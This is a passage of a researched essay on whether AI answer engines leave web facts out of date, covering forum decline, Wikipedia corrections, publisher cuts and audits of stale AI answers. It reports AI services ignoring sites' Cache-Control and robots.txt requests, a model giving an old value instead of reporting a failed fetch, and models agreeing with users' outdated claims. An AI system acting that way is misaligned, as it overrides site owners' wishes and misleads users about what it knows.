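Stack Overflow has fared far worse. Its users asked 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). The decline began before ChatGPT, and many people blamed unfriendly moderators. Questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, from 2.18 million a year to 1.34 million, and then by 92% by 2025, to about 109,000. These counts exclude deleted questions and don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

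Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that in the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% while those combining topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,670 a month. At first, people seemed to be taking routine questions to the chatbot and bringing the interesting ones to the site. That can't have lasted, because the rise implies about 43,000 such questions a month, and in July 2026 the site received 1,442 questions of every kind.

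Stack Overflow is a poor guide to Wikipedia, though, because its volunteers could contribute less even without a loss of readers. Contributions there start with somebody who wants an answer, and a chatbot can give that person one directly. Someone who corrects a museum director's name on Wikipedia isn't looking for an answer. The comparison does show how upkeep can depend on people with a problem. When a programmer finds that an old answer no longer works in the current version of the software and asks again, the replies bring the site up to date. Without the new question, the old answer stays at the top.

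On Reddit, by contrast, participation rose in communities that Google's AI Overviews could cite, at least for a time. Google doesn't let Overviews draw on sexually explicit communities, although these still appear in ordinary search results. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) used this rule to compare daily activity in about 105,000 communities from January 2024 to July 2025, before and after Google extended Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. Comments in the communities that Overviews could cite rose by 12.0% relative to the others, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest increases.

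The comparison assumes that the two kinds of community would otherwise have followed the same trend. Anything else that put people off the explicit communities, such as new age checks, would look like a gain for the others. Reddit may also be unusual, because Overviews cite it more often than almost any other site and it has a data agreement with Google.

The effect was more than twice as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in those that deal in facts. Zhang, Cui and Zhang reason that a summary can replace a factual discussion but only draws attention to discussions of personal experience. After Google launched AI Mode, which lets users ask follow-up questions, the extra gain for experience-based communities turned slightly negative for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of people commenting.

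New comments don't correct old ones, so a 2023 comment saying that the Berlin immigration office took six weeks would stay as it is. But a new comment saying that it now takes five months carries a date, so an answer engine can use the newer one. Bouliane's readers used to supply that kind of information, and Reddit could replace some of it. Zhang, Cui and Zhang found no measurable change in the number of new posts, as opposed to comments.

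### How quickly editors correct a fact that has changed

Edits and comments are only a proxy for how long a changed fact stays wrong. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), Magnus tested how often editors quickly corrected small false statements in articles. He repeated the test fifteen years later and found "surprisingly similar results" (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023). This is encouraging because the community had changed a good deal in between.

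However, a planted error is easier to catch than an outdated fact. When somebody inserts a false claim, the change appears in the article's history and on the watchlists of editors who follow it. But a museum's article can become outdated without any edit when the museum appoints a new director, so somebody who knows about the appointment has to report or correct it.

Retracted scientific papers are closer to the problem, because a citation that was sound when an editor added it becomes unsound later. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes research by Haohan Shi and others, who found 1,181 Wikipedia citations to retracted papers. Just over half dated from before the retraction. Editors dealt with many of those quickly, but the median time to a correction was 3.68 years. If that median covers only corrected citations, the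 typical delay is longer. Few readers would notice a retraction, so editors presumably update an article much sooner when a mayor dies.

Neither study shows whether corrections have slowed since answer engines arrived, and no published study seems to have tested this for Wikipedia or Wikidata. Both sites keep a public, dated record of every edit, so a researcher could compile a list of changes from outside sources, such as election results for mayors, museums' announcements of new directors and company registers for closures, then count the days until each site had the right fact. The list has to come from outside because the edit history doesn't show changes that nobody recorded, which are the cases that matter most. The researcher would need to count bots' corrections separately.

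To isolate the effect of lost visits, the study could use the design of *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* and compare English articles with their German versions before and after May 2024, up to the end of that year. The effect might be small. If readers make the corrections and the delay is inversely proportional to visits, a 5% loss of visits would lengthen a seven-day delay to about 7.4 days. Delays vary widely by chance, so on standard assumptions, reliably detecting such a small difference would take about 12,000 changes in each language and period, or 48,000 in total. Detecting a 20% increase in delays would take fewer than 1,000 in each.

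## Whether publishers and businesses update less when visits fall

Unlike Wikipedia, commercial publishers rarely keep a public record of when facts were corrected, so the evidence on how they maintain their pages is indirect. Answer engines would make those pages stale only if lost visits reduced a publisher's revenue, the lost revenue led to cuts, and the cuts fell on the work of checking old pages. Company reports document the first step fairly well and the second in part, but the third is mostly guesswork.

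### What lost visits cost

People Inc. (which owns *People* and Allrecipes), Ziff Davis and the publisher of *USA TODAY* all lost a much smaller percentage of their revenue than of their visits between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The figures come from Rijo's *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions* (2026), Rijo's account of Ziff Davis, and Editor and Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*.

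| Publisher | Visits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| People Inc. | core web sessions down 26% | digital advertising down 8% |
| Ziff Davis | visits from Google's unpaid results down 37% | advertising and performance marketing down 7.7% |
| USA TODAY Co. | monthly visitors down 14% | all digital revenue down 5.1% |

Part of the reason is that search visitors bring in little advertising money per view. Mike Reed, the chief executive of USA TODAY Co., called them the company's lowest-value users, judged by what advertisers pay per thousand views. Publishers also have income that doesn't depend on visits to their own sites. People Inc.'s licensing revenue rose 49% in the same quarter, to $52.7 million.

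In 2025 Ziff Davis's chief executive, Vivek Shah, said that 35% of revenue depended on traffic and that half of this came from search, according to Digiday. Roughly 17.5% of revenue therefore depended on search traffic. If this part had shrunk in line with the 37% fall in Google visits, total revenue would have fallen by about 6.5%. The company reported a fall of 5.6%. Its other businesses rose and fell for other reasons, so the match is partly luck, but it fits the idea that lost visits reduce traffic-dependent revenue roughly in proportion.

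A company can lose little revenue overall while its pages that depend on visits from search lose a lot. USA TODAY Co.'s indirect digital advertising, the kind that depends on people arriving from search, fell 32%. PPC Land describes an analysis of 1,200 publishers by Index Exchange, an advertising marketplace, in which health and nutrition sites had 40% to 50% fewer chances to show an advertisement over 2025, compared with 7% fewer for news. A publisher can make up the difference with events and video, but those don't bring in revenue for a page of ticket prices, so a publisher that is doing well may still have no reason to check that page.

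Small sites often have nothing to sell besides advertising. Digital Citizen, a technology site run by three or four people, earned its income mostly from display ads. The travel blog The Planet D shut down after its traffic fell 90% following the launch of AI Overviews, according to Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025).

### Which cuts companies blame on AI

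The clearest case is Business Insider, which told staff on 2 December 2026 that it would become a smaller company, cutting about 25% of jobs. In memos included in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), its chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that the company could rely less on search engines and social networks for visitors, and that AI was answering more questions itself. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had already cut 21% of staff in May 2025, when Baesler's predecessor warned that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. If it hired nobody in between, the two rounds leave about 59 of every 100 jobs. A new chief executive has some reason to blame outside forces for layoffs, and Baesler also blamed social platforms, but few other companies name AI answers as a cause so plainly.

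The link between AI answers and cuts is more doubtful at USA TODAY Co. It announced $100 million a year of cost cuts in November 2026, and Reed cited changes in how people search, along with inflation. But its search-dependent advertising fell by roughly $47 million a year, or 32%, to about $100 million. Even if AI answers had caused all of that decline, it would account for less than half of the cuts, and the company also blames the decline on the loss of an advertising partner and a Google policy against sites that hijack the back button. Total revenue fell by about $41 million in the quarter, of which only about $13 million was digital. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) points out that most of the fall was in print and commercial work. Gannett (2025), as the company was then called, also reported completing an earlier $100 million cost-cutting programme in the autumn of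 2025.

Ziff Davis will reduce its headcount by 10% by the end of 2026. AI now writes more than 90% of the company's proposed software changes, so some of the lost jobs may be in programming rather than in checking reviews. Job cuts at the British publisher Future are more closely linked to reviews. Tobitt (2026), in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews*, reports job losses at its technology brands and says the British audience of one of them, Tom's Guide, has fallen 55% from its level before AI Overviews launched.

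Other layoffs in 2026 have little to do with lost search visits. The broadcaster E.W. Scripps cut 12% of its workforce in an overhaul that relies on AI and automation (Katz, *E.W. Scripps to Become an 'AI-Powered Broadcast Journalism Company' After Sweeping Layoffs*, 2026). Using AI to do the work with fewer people might even make it cheaper to keep information up to date. BuzzFeed laid off about 180 people, a third of its staff, in the first big cut under its new owner (Dina, *BuzzFeed cuts a third of its staff, and AI didn’t save it*, 2026). BBC News is closing more than 100 roles to save £5.5 million (Editor and Publisher, *BBC News slashing 100 jobs*). Counting all these as jobs lost to AI answers would greatly overstate the effect of lost visits.

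Overfishing.org, which a volunteer had run for 21 years without advertising, probably lost its readers for some reason other than AI Overviews, such as a change in Google's ranking. PPC Land blames Overviews for the site's closure, but traffic began to disappear in late 2023 and the owner announced the closure in February 2024, three months before Google turned Overviews on by default for Americans.

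### From fewer staff to fewer corrections

Suppose a publisher has many pages like the museum ticket page described earlier, where the price changes twice a year. If the publisher checks each page every 37 days, the price is wrong about 10% of the time. If it then has a quarter fewer hours for checking, it can check every page less often, or keep checking three quarters of the pages every 37 days and stop checking the rest.

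| Response | Share of prices wrong, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 10% | 10% |
| Check every page a quarter less often | 13% | 13% |
| Stop checking a quarter of the pages | 22% | 31% |

The same cut in updating does far more damage when it falls on a few pages than when it is spread across many. Abandoning pages is also easier for a manager, who can close a section or end a series but would struggle to make everyone check things slightly less.

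Publishers' plans indicate where their remaining staff will go. Business Insider is dividing its newsroom into specialist franchises led by named journalists and a second group for breaking news, personal essays and first-person stories. Ziff Davis is moving towards video, apps, email and selling through social media. It is hard to see who would update a three-year-old guide to cancelling a phone contract under either plan. Wirecutter, the product-review site of the *New York Times*, is a partial counterexample. *Inside Wirecutter's push to diversify beyond affiliate revenue as AI reshapes discovery* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the site is adding new categories and new kinds of advertising. More categories could pay for more checking, but they also mean more reviews that can go out of date.

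The closest thing to direct evidence on old pages is an Axios analysis summarised by PPC Land. Axios found that many older sites stay online with little maintenance and accumulate broken links and outdated information, while traffic to sites that already existed five years ago has fallen by more than 11%. This agrees with what Bouliane heard from other website owners, but the article doesn't give the number of neglected sites or the date the neglect began. Some of the neglect certainly began before Google launched Overviews. Pew Research Center found that by October 2023, a quarter of all pages that had existed at some point in the previous ten years were gone, and 23% of news pages had at least one broken link.

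Some publishers have started to delete or merge old pages instead of updating them. This is better for answer engines than leaving the pages out of date, because a page that no longer exists can't give them a wrong price. But someone who wants to know the price in 2019 can no longer find it there.

### Blocking AI crawlers

Websites can also respond to lost visits by blocking AI companies' crawlers. These crawlers also cost sites more than older ones because they crawl more deeply and intensively, according to McKay and Spina (2026), in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI*. By August 2024, more than 35% of the 1,000 largest websites blocked GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training pages. OpenAI uses other software to fetch pages during a search, so blocking GPTBot alone affects what a model learns in training more than what it can look up.

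In August 2026, McKay and Spina wrote that Cloudflare would block AI crawlers by default from 15 September on pages that carry advertising. Cloudflare manages at least 30% of the 10,000 largest sites, so they expected up to 30% of top sites to drop out of AI Overviews. The actual share will probably be well below that, because the default covers only pages with advertising and owners who want to be in AI answers can presumably change it. Few owners would also block Google's search crawler, which supplies AI Overviews as well as search results.

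Blocking AI crawlers may not protect a publisher's visits. According to PPC Land, research published in December 2025 found that publishers who blocked the crawlers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human traffic, compared with publishers who didn't. Part of the 23% must be visits from the crawlers themselves. The 14% is more worrying, though publishers who were already losing readers may have been quicker to block.

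Careful and careless sites don't block AI engines equally often, which can make AI answers less accurate. Suppose ten pages give the Louvre's Friday closing time. Seven have the current time, 9 p.m., and three still have the old one, 9:45. If four of the seven block an engine and none of the three do, the engine finds three pages for each time. It is then much more likely to give the outdated time, even though no more pages have become outdated.

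McKay and Spina report that sites containing misinformation are far less likely to ban AI crawlers. Stale sites are probably also less likely to ban them, because somebody has to add the block and an abandoned site has nobody to do it. Cloudflare's default could partly undo this bias by blocking crawlers on abandoned sites too, so an engine would lose some stale pages along with the good ones.

The Louvre won't block anyone who might send it customers. So blocking matters least for facts that an organization publishes about itself and most for facts that only an independent site collects, such as how long the Berlin immigration office really takes.

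### Businesses have more copies to correct

A restaurant that starts opening on Mondays still wants its customers to know, however they find out. But the old hours can now do harm in more places. Besides its own website, the restaurant may have a Google listing, an entry on Apple's maps, pages on two review sites, one on a booking service, one on a delivery app, and a line in the tourist office's directory. Someone looking at a list of links could prefer the restaurant's own site, but an answer engine may take the hours from any of these eight places, and the customer may never notice which.

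If each correction takes ten minutes, correcting all eight places takes 80 minutes instead of ten. That's still well worth doing when the mistake costs €600 a week. But for a single closed evening, such as a private party, the owner would have to change all eight places and then change them back, spending nearly three hours to spare a few people a wasted trip. Owners will probably make corrections for permanent changes, but often not for temporary ones.

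Even a conscientious owner who gets each of the eight places right 90% of the time will have all of them right only 43% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. The owner also can't easily tell which copy matters, because a customer who stays home after a chatbot used a forgotten directory doesn't call to report the error.

For shops, prices are harder to keep up to date. A shop can list its products, prices and stock in a product feed, a file that other companies' systems read. A large retailer can generate its website and feeds from one database, so a single correction updates both with almost no extra work. A hardware store that types its prices into three systems by hand has to correct each one separately. The work therefore grows most for the smallest businesses, which also have the fewest people to do it.

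Little is documented about how well owners keep their business details up to date across the web. A useful audit would start from businesses known to have changed their hours and count how many online copies still had the old hours after a week, a month and a year. Comparing copies on a single day is less informative because it doesn't show how long a mismatch has lasted.

Some of the copies also belong to companies with problems of their own, such as Yelp, which lists local businesses and sells them advertising. Rijo notes that Yelp's ad clicks have fallen for seven straight quarters. Ad clicks can fall without visits falling, and Yelp may keep its listings accurate regardless. But when a restaurant closes for good, it is up to directories to notice.

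### Charities and public bodies

Charities are a test of whether websites are kept up to date when the motive isn't money from visitors. McPhee (2026) reports in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* that Blood Cancer UK's leukaemia page has lost 53% of its views, and its pages on other blood cancers and related conditions have lost between 17% and 45%. Views of its general information hub have held fairly steady. Much of Google's 270-word answer on what to do about blood cancer comes from the charity's site.

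Blood Cancer UK wants patients to have the right facts, so it has as much reason as ever to correct the leukaemia page. It may have more, because a mistake there can now pass into Google's answer and reach people who never open the page. Page views were already a poor measure of a charity's usefulness, and they are now a worse one. The danger is that a manager who looks only at views when deciding where to spend money will conclude that half the readers have lost interest.

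Funding that doesn't come from advertising can also depend on audience size. Rest of World, a nonprofit that reports on technology outside the West, started with a $60 million funding commitment. After a sharp fall in traffic over 18 months, it plans to stop publishing independently in January 2027 unless it finds a new home, according to Katz (2026), in *Tech News Outlet Rest of World Faces Shutdown After 6 Years*. Nobody has established that AI answers caused the fall.

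A public body can also end a reference work for reasons unrelated to readers. In February 2026 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) closed *The World Factbook*, its free guide to the population, government and economy of every country. Its farewell notice gave no reason. There is no good evidence that AI answers caused the closure, and the CIA never earned anything from the visits. National statistics offices still publish their own population figures, so someone still maintains most of the facts. But the staff who gathered them in one place and replaced last year's figures are gone. Saved copies of the Factbook will stay online, and an answer engine that uses one in 2030 will find facts from 2026, such as the names of presidents.

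Public funding does not guarantee minor upkeep either. In the same Pew research, 21% of government pages had at least one broken link, close to the 23% of news pages.

### How to measure upkeep directly

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether websites update pages less often when those pages are more exposed to AI answers. Researchers could do one using the dated copies of web pages stored by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library.

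A researcher would begin with facts that changed on a known date, such as ticket prices at several hundred museums or visa fees, using the owners' archived pages to date each change. The researcher would then find guides that had published the old figure and check their archived copies to see when each guide corrected it, if it ever did. Only a change to the figure itself should count. If the study counted any new text, it would treat Sortiraparis's page on the Louvre as freshly updated. A new "last updated" date is even weaker evidence that a guide corrected the figure.

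Exposure to AI answers is harder to measure, since publishers don't release visits page by page. Researchers could instead use the fact that Google launched AI Overviews at different times in different countries, as they did for Wikipedia. They could compare how quickly American and German guides corrected their pages before May 2024 and in the months after, when only the American guides faced Overviews. The sample has to include abandoned pages, because an average of only the corrections found would leave out pages that were never corrected, where the damage matters most.

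The archive could make a page seem slower to update after it loses readers, because it tends to copy popular pages more often and a correction becomes visible only in the next copy. If the archive copies a page every ten days, a correction shows up about five days late on average. If it then starts copying the page every 60 days, a correction shows up about 30 days late. The guide would appear to have become 25 days slower even though its staff were as prompt as before. To avoid this, the researcher would have to use fewer of the earlier copies, spaced as far apart as the later ones, or start a new sample now and save every page once a week.

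## How often AI answers are out of date, and where the error arises

A guide that nobody corrects misleads an answer engine's users only if the engine draws on it. An engine can also give an outdated fact months after the maintainer corrected it. The table shows five ways an engine could give someone the Louvre's old Friday closing time, 9:45 p.m.

| Fault | What happens | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
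| Uncorrected source | The engine finds only guides that still give 9:45 | The guides' publishers |
| Old stored copy | The engine reuses a copy of the museum's page from before the hours changed | The engine's owner |
| Poor ranking | The museum's page is right, but an old guide comes above it in the search results | The engine's owner or the guide's publisher |
| Reading only the snippet | The model gets two lines of an old guide and never opens the museum's page | The engine's owner |
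| Training outweighs the page | The model has the museum's page open and still gives the time it learned in training | The engine's owner |

Only uncorrected sources bear directly on maintainers' motives for updating pages. Ranking and snippet errors can overlap with this fault, because an engine can rank an old guide too high or show a misleading snippet from it only if the guide is still online. Many of the old pages an engine finds are news stories and announcements that were correct when published. Nobody expects publishers to rewrite these, so their presence on the web is not a sign of neglect.

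### What audits of AI assistants found

In one of the largest international audits of how AI assistants handle news, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 2025, and journalists graded more than 3,000 answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised the audit with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, which could be invented details, outdated ones or both. The audit doesn't separate outdated facts from other mistakes, so it shows only that the share of seriously outdated answers was below 20%.

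RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that outdated information was among the most common problems testers found in AI answers. When the testers asked who the Pope was in late May or early June, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one of them that it was Francis, who had died in April. Few facts on the web had more people updating them that month, so the error can't have come from neglected sources.

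The companies have since replaced those models. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the exercise regularly, but no second round seems to have appeared. More recent audits also look at other faults. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right while failing on context and judgement. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The title suggests that an answer can change overnight, which would be hard to blame on a web page that stayed the same.

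*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested search systems on questions about news from after the models' training. Accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the search software and how many searches it could make. All the systems had the same web to search, so most of that variation must come from the systems themselves. However, the questions were deliberately hard, and a wrong answer was not necessarily outdated.

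There seems to be no independent audit of how accurately AI answers give business hours, prices and addresses. The closest is *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026), which tested AI recommendations of cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. The paper discloses that Norly, the company that paid for and ran the audit, has a commercial interest in the subject, but Norly registered its plan before collecting the main data. It listed 4,776 venues from Google's map data and repeatedly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 96 traveller questions.

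The 2,208 answers mentioned venues 12,439 times, and 93 of those mentions (about 0.7%) were of places that had closed for good. If no answer named more than one of these, about one answer in 24 included a closed venue. The true figure is probably higher, because 12% of the mentions never matched a known venue, and the check would have missed any closed venue that Google still listed as open. The 93 mentions were of only 14 venues. Invented venues were much rarer, with one probably fictitious name accounting for 10 mentions.

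Neglected sources should matter most when a business closes, because no owner is left to correct them. The websites the assistants cited most often included regional guides and lists of places to eat, which stay out of date until somebody removes the closed restaurants. But the count alone doesn't show that outdated pages caused the errors, because a model can also name a closed restaurant that it learned about in training. The audit also didn't test whether the hours, prices or addresses of open venues were right, so there is still no good estimate of how often an assistant gives the wrong closing time for a museum.

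### Answering without opening the page

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed since mid-February 2026, after the training of the models they tested had ended. The facts included athletes' clubs, companies' quarterly revenue, deaths and the wording of drug labels. For each one, a maintainer had already put the new value in a public record or on a Wikipedia page. If a model gave the old value, the error therefore usually arose somewhere between the corrected page and the answer.

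The study first tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with OpenAI's web search. It then gave Luna and six set-ups of open-weight models, which anyone can download, the same ten saved search results for each fact. The models could open the pages behind those results, which always included the page with the right answer.

On simple questions such as "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?", the models with saved results were right 86% to 95% of the time, excluding cases where they declined to answer. Luna was right 93.5% of the time with its own search, compared with 23% on questions of this kind without any search. The remaining errors include both outdated values and other wrong values.

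Stale answers were more common when a model relied on snippets:

| What the model did | Answers tested | Stale answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened no page | 1,366 | 87 | 6.4% |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 990 | 17 | 1.7% |
| Opened a page and cited it | 632 | 8 | 1.3% |

Of 2,988 answers, 112 (a little under 4%) were out of date, and more than three quarters of those came from models that had not opened any page. The gap was widest in sport, where open-weight models gave the old club 20% of the time when they relied on snippets alone and 2% of the time when they cited a page they had opened.

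The study's main example concerns PayPal. On 8 August 2026, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the company's chief executive. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. Luna searched once, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. PayPal hardly seems neglectful here, since it has good reason to publish its chief executive's name and companies don't normally update the names in old announcements. An engine that treats everything on an owner's website as current will make this mistake however careful the owner is.

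Snippets often contained both the old and new values. In sport, the ten results included the player's new club for 72% of the facts and the old club for 70%. For drug labels, the snippets had the new wording only 8% of the time and never the old, so a model that didn't open the label usually had no evidence for either. For 62 of the 223 facts tested with saved results, the page with the reference answer wasn't among the search engine's first ten results, so the researchers added it. In ordinary use, a model would have had to find the fact elsewhere or search again.

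Models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others, so these comparisons don't prove that opening the page prevents the error. A test on 50 athletes who had changed clubs is stronger evidence. Each prompt said the athlete played for the old club and asked whether that was accurate. When Google's open-weight model gemma-4-31b had to find the answer among the search results, it wrongly agreed 14 times in 50 and opened no page in any of those cases. When the researchers put the player's Wikipedia page into the prompt, it never agreed. With the same change, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 11 errors in 47 to one in 50.

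Alibaba's small model qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors in 49 to 8 in 49. Without search results, it had agreed with the old club only once in 50, so the old search results must have caused most of its errors.

How much a model reads depends on both the model and the product around it. Luna answered from snippets in 54% of cases with OpenAI's search, but in only 10% with the researchers' saved results. Out-of-date answers may also be more common in everyday use than these figures suggest, because most prompts made the models end with a fixed answer line that let them reply that they couldn't verify the claim. In a check without search, that line reduced how often Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

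### Wrong answers from the right pages

Opening the right page doesn't always help. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on 144 harder questions. Each required combining facts from several pages, and at least one of those facts changes quickly. Writers had revised 64 of the questions until leading models failed to answer them.

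With web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 70% right, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 51% and 49%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, got 40%. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better. The scores are somewhat too low because some of the answer keys were wrong. In 76% of those keys, the correct answer had changed after the key was written.

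Hu and colleagues then looked for the cause of each failure. They checked whether the model's searches had found the pages it needed. They also gave the model only those pages and asked again. If it answered correctly, they put the other pages back and asked a third time. If it then failed, the other pages had misled it.

Of the 18 classified failures for GPT-5.4, 16 involved a mistake made after the search and five involved the search itself, with some involving both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, all 26 involved a mistake after the search, and six also involved the search. The numbers are small, but the pattern is too strong to be chance. The main problem for both models was that conflicting pages misled them.

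In a controlled version of the test, outdated pages lowered accuracy only modestly. GPT-5.4-mini got 71% right with only the correct pages and 65% when Hu and colleagues added outdated ones. It got 56% when the added pages also included recent ones that answered a slightly different question, such as the record in the United States instead of the world record. Similarly, a recent page about one exhibition's opening times could lead an AI to give the wrong hours for the Louvre.

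The models relied heavily on dates. When the researchers swapped the dates of the correct page and the outdated ones without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7 points. A model that judges a page by its date will correctly discount an old news story but wrongly trust Sortiraparis's page on the Louvre, which lists new events alongside old ticket prices. A neglected page that still receives new material therefore probably misleads answer engines more than an abandoned one does.

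To study why a model might give an old value even when it has been given the new one, Walters and colleagues looked inside three open-weight models while the models answered questions about transferred players. They estimated how strongly each model favoured each possible answer at each stage of its calculation. When two of the models failed, the new club was ahead for a while, but the old one overtook it in the last stages. In the third model's failures, the old club was ahead throughout.

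That looks like the models relying on old training instead of new evidence, but the prompt also stated the old club as a fact, so they may have been following the user. The experiment alone can't show which. Either way, the player's current page was in the prompt, and updating it further would not have changed the answer.

### How long engines keep old copies

Chen and colleagues measured what happens to a page after an engine has fetched it. Between September and November 2026, they put test pages on two of their own websites and asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google about them. Each page contained codes that nobody could guess. If an answer included the right code and the website had received no new request, the engine must have used a stored copy.

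In every completed trial, the developer services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused one customer's copy of a web page for another customer. A publisher who charges per fetch may therefore be paid once for many answers. Among the apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot shared copies between accounts every time, and Grok did so in two of three trials. Gemini reused a page only within the same account, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched it again for every question.

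To measure how far behind the answers were, the researchers used eight public counters that only go up, such as the number of the latest post on a discussion site or the length of a blockchain. They asked each service for the current value every 45 minutes for about three days. An answer that matched the value from two hours earlier was two hours out of date.

| Company | Typical lag on the counters | When a corrected test page reached answers |
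|---|---|---|
| Google | almost none | not tested |
| OpenAI | about an hour | from about 30 minutes, but unreliably |
| xAI | about eight hours | after a day or more |
| Anthropic | about eleven hours | after a day or more |

Each company had exceptions. In most rounds, Anthropic's answers about one counter from a US standards agency came from a copy more than ten days old. Google's answers were sometimes up to 60 hours behind when its fetch had failed and the model gave an old value instead of reporting that it had none. On 90 popular homepages that change often, 65% of Anthropic's answers used a copy more than an hour old, and 7% used one more than a week old.

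In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's service fetched the new version of a page but still answered from the old one. Chen and colleagues think the fetch may only refresh the stored copy for the next question. If so, the first person to ask after a page changes gets the old version. That would hardly matter for a popular page, but a village museum's page might get only one question in a long while. The museum's staff could see in their log that ChatGPT had collected the new hours and wrongly conclude that the person asking had received them.

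Websites have a standard way to prevent this. With each page they can send an instruction, called Cache-Control, that states how long others may reuse a copy. The researchers tried 19 settings. OpenAI kept its copies for about half an hour regardless of the setting, and xAI never fetched a page again during the 80-minute test. Anthropic ignored the instruction until mid-October. It then began to obey the strictest setting, which forbids keeping a copy, but not for the standards agency's counter. Software can also check, using little data, whether a page has changed since its last visit, but none of the three companies' developer services did this.

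The services also largely ignored two other standard signals. Only Anthropic's fetcher requested robots.txt before fetching pages for users, and no service obeyed a website's request to wait ten seconds before trying again. Some services also kept reporting a test page as broken after it came back. Anthropic's answers did so for as long as the test lasted, up to about 11 hours.

An engine can also fetch a current page and lose the fact while converting it into text:

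- None of the three companies' fetchers read text that a page adds through JavaScript, the code that many modern sites use to fill in their content.
- None read JSON-LD, a hidden block of structured data in which sites give search engines facts such as opening hours. About 40% of the popular homepages that the researchers checked contain one.
- OpenAI's fetcher downloaded files in Markdown, XML, CSV and Word formats and then discarded them. Google's refused many XML files.
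- xAI's used only the first half megabyte of a page and didn't tell the user.

Suppose a museum's website loads its hours with JavaScript, while an old guide gives them as plain text. An engine that doesn't run JavaScript would find the hours only in the guide. The user would still get the old time of 9:45, even though the museum had corrected its page. Because the engine would cite the guide, the error would seem to come from a source that no one had updated.

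Stored copies cause very little of the error in facts that change rarely. If a ticket price changes twice a year, the chance that it changed in the last eleven hours is about one in 400. A week-old copy would be wrong about 4% of the time, while the guide in the earlier example, which checks every 37 days, has the wrong price 10% of the time. Stored copies matter much more for train delays, or for a restaurant that posts a notice in the afternoon that it will be closed that evening.

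The study's test websites were new, and engines may treat established ones differently. The questions gave the engine the page's address, so ranking had no effect. Only the companies know how often they answer from stored copies, so the lags can't be used to calculate what share of all answers is out of date.

### How much of the error comes from neglected sources

The best available clue to where the error arises comes from the questions in *Retrieved but Not Read* that asked for sources. The stale answers to these questions included 33 citations for the outdated claim. In 27 of them, the cited page contradicted the answer. At most six (18%) pointed to a page that supported it, and some of those may have been old news stories or announcements, like PayPal's, rather than neglected pages.

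This isn't a strict limit, since a model can take an old value from one page and cite another. But for facts with a well-maintained public source, such as who runs a large company or who is Pope, it seems fair to attribute fewer than one in five stale answers to neglected sources.

The share could be far higher for other facts, such as restaurant closures, or the true waiting time at the Berlin immigration office once Bouliane stops collecting it. These have no maintained source by default, so most stale answers about them may come from pages that nobody corrected, but no study has tested this. Researchers need to know the right answer, so they tend to choose facts with reliable records, and maintainers are least likely to neglect those facts.

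Today's stale answers are poor evidence that upkeep of facts on the web is already failing, because most of the errors measured so far arise after somebody has corrected the fact. AI companies could fix those errors without paying anyone to maintain sources. Doing so would raise the share of stale answers caused by neglected sources, even if those sources got no worse. For example, if neglected sources caused 15 of every 100 stale answers and the companies halved the other 85, about 58 would remain, and neglected sources would cause roughly a quarter of them.

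### How to measure the share

A researcher would start with a random list of recently changed facts, including closures from company registers and new prices at small museums. They would need to ask each question several times, because answers vary. When Pitenin repeated a question to the same assistant, only 22% to 45% of the venues named in either answer appeared in both, depending on the assistant.

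For each stale answer, the researcher would save the pages the engine had found and change one thing at a time. Adding a random tag to a page's address could test for an old stored copy, because it makes the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI download the page again. Chen and colleagues tried this on the 90 homepages. For Anthropic, the normal address gave an old answer and the tagged address a current one for 20 pages, and the reverse happened for three. For the other companies the result was unclear, mostly because the models often quoted the wrong part of a page or couldn't read it. The models should have less trouble with short facts such as closing times.

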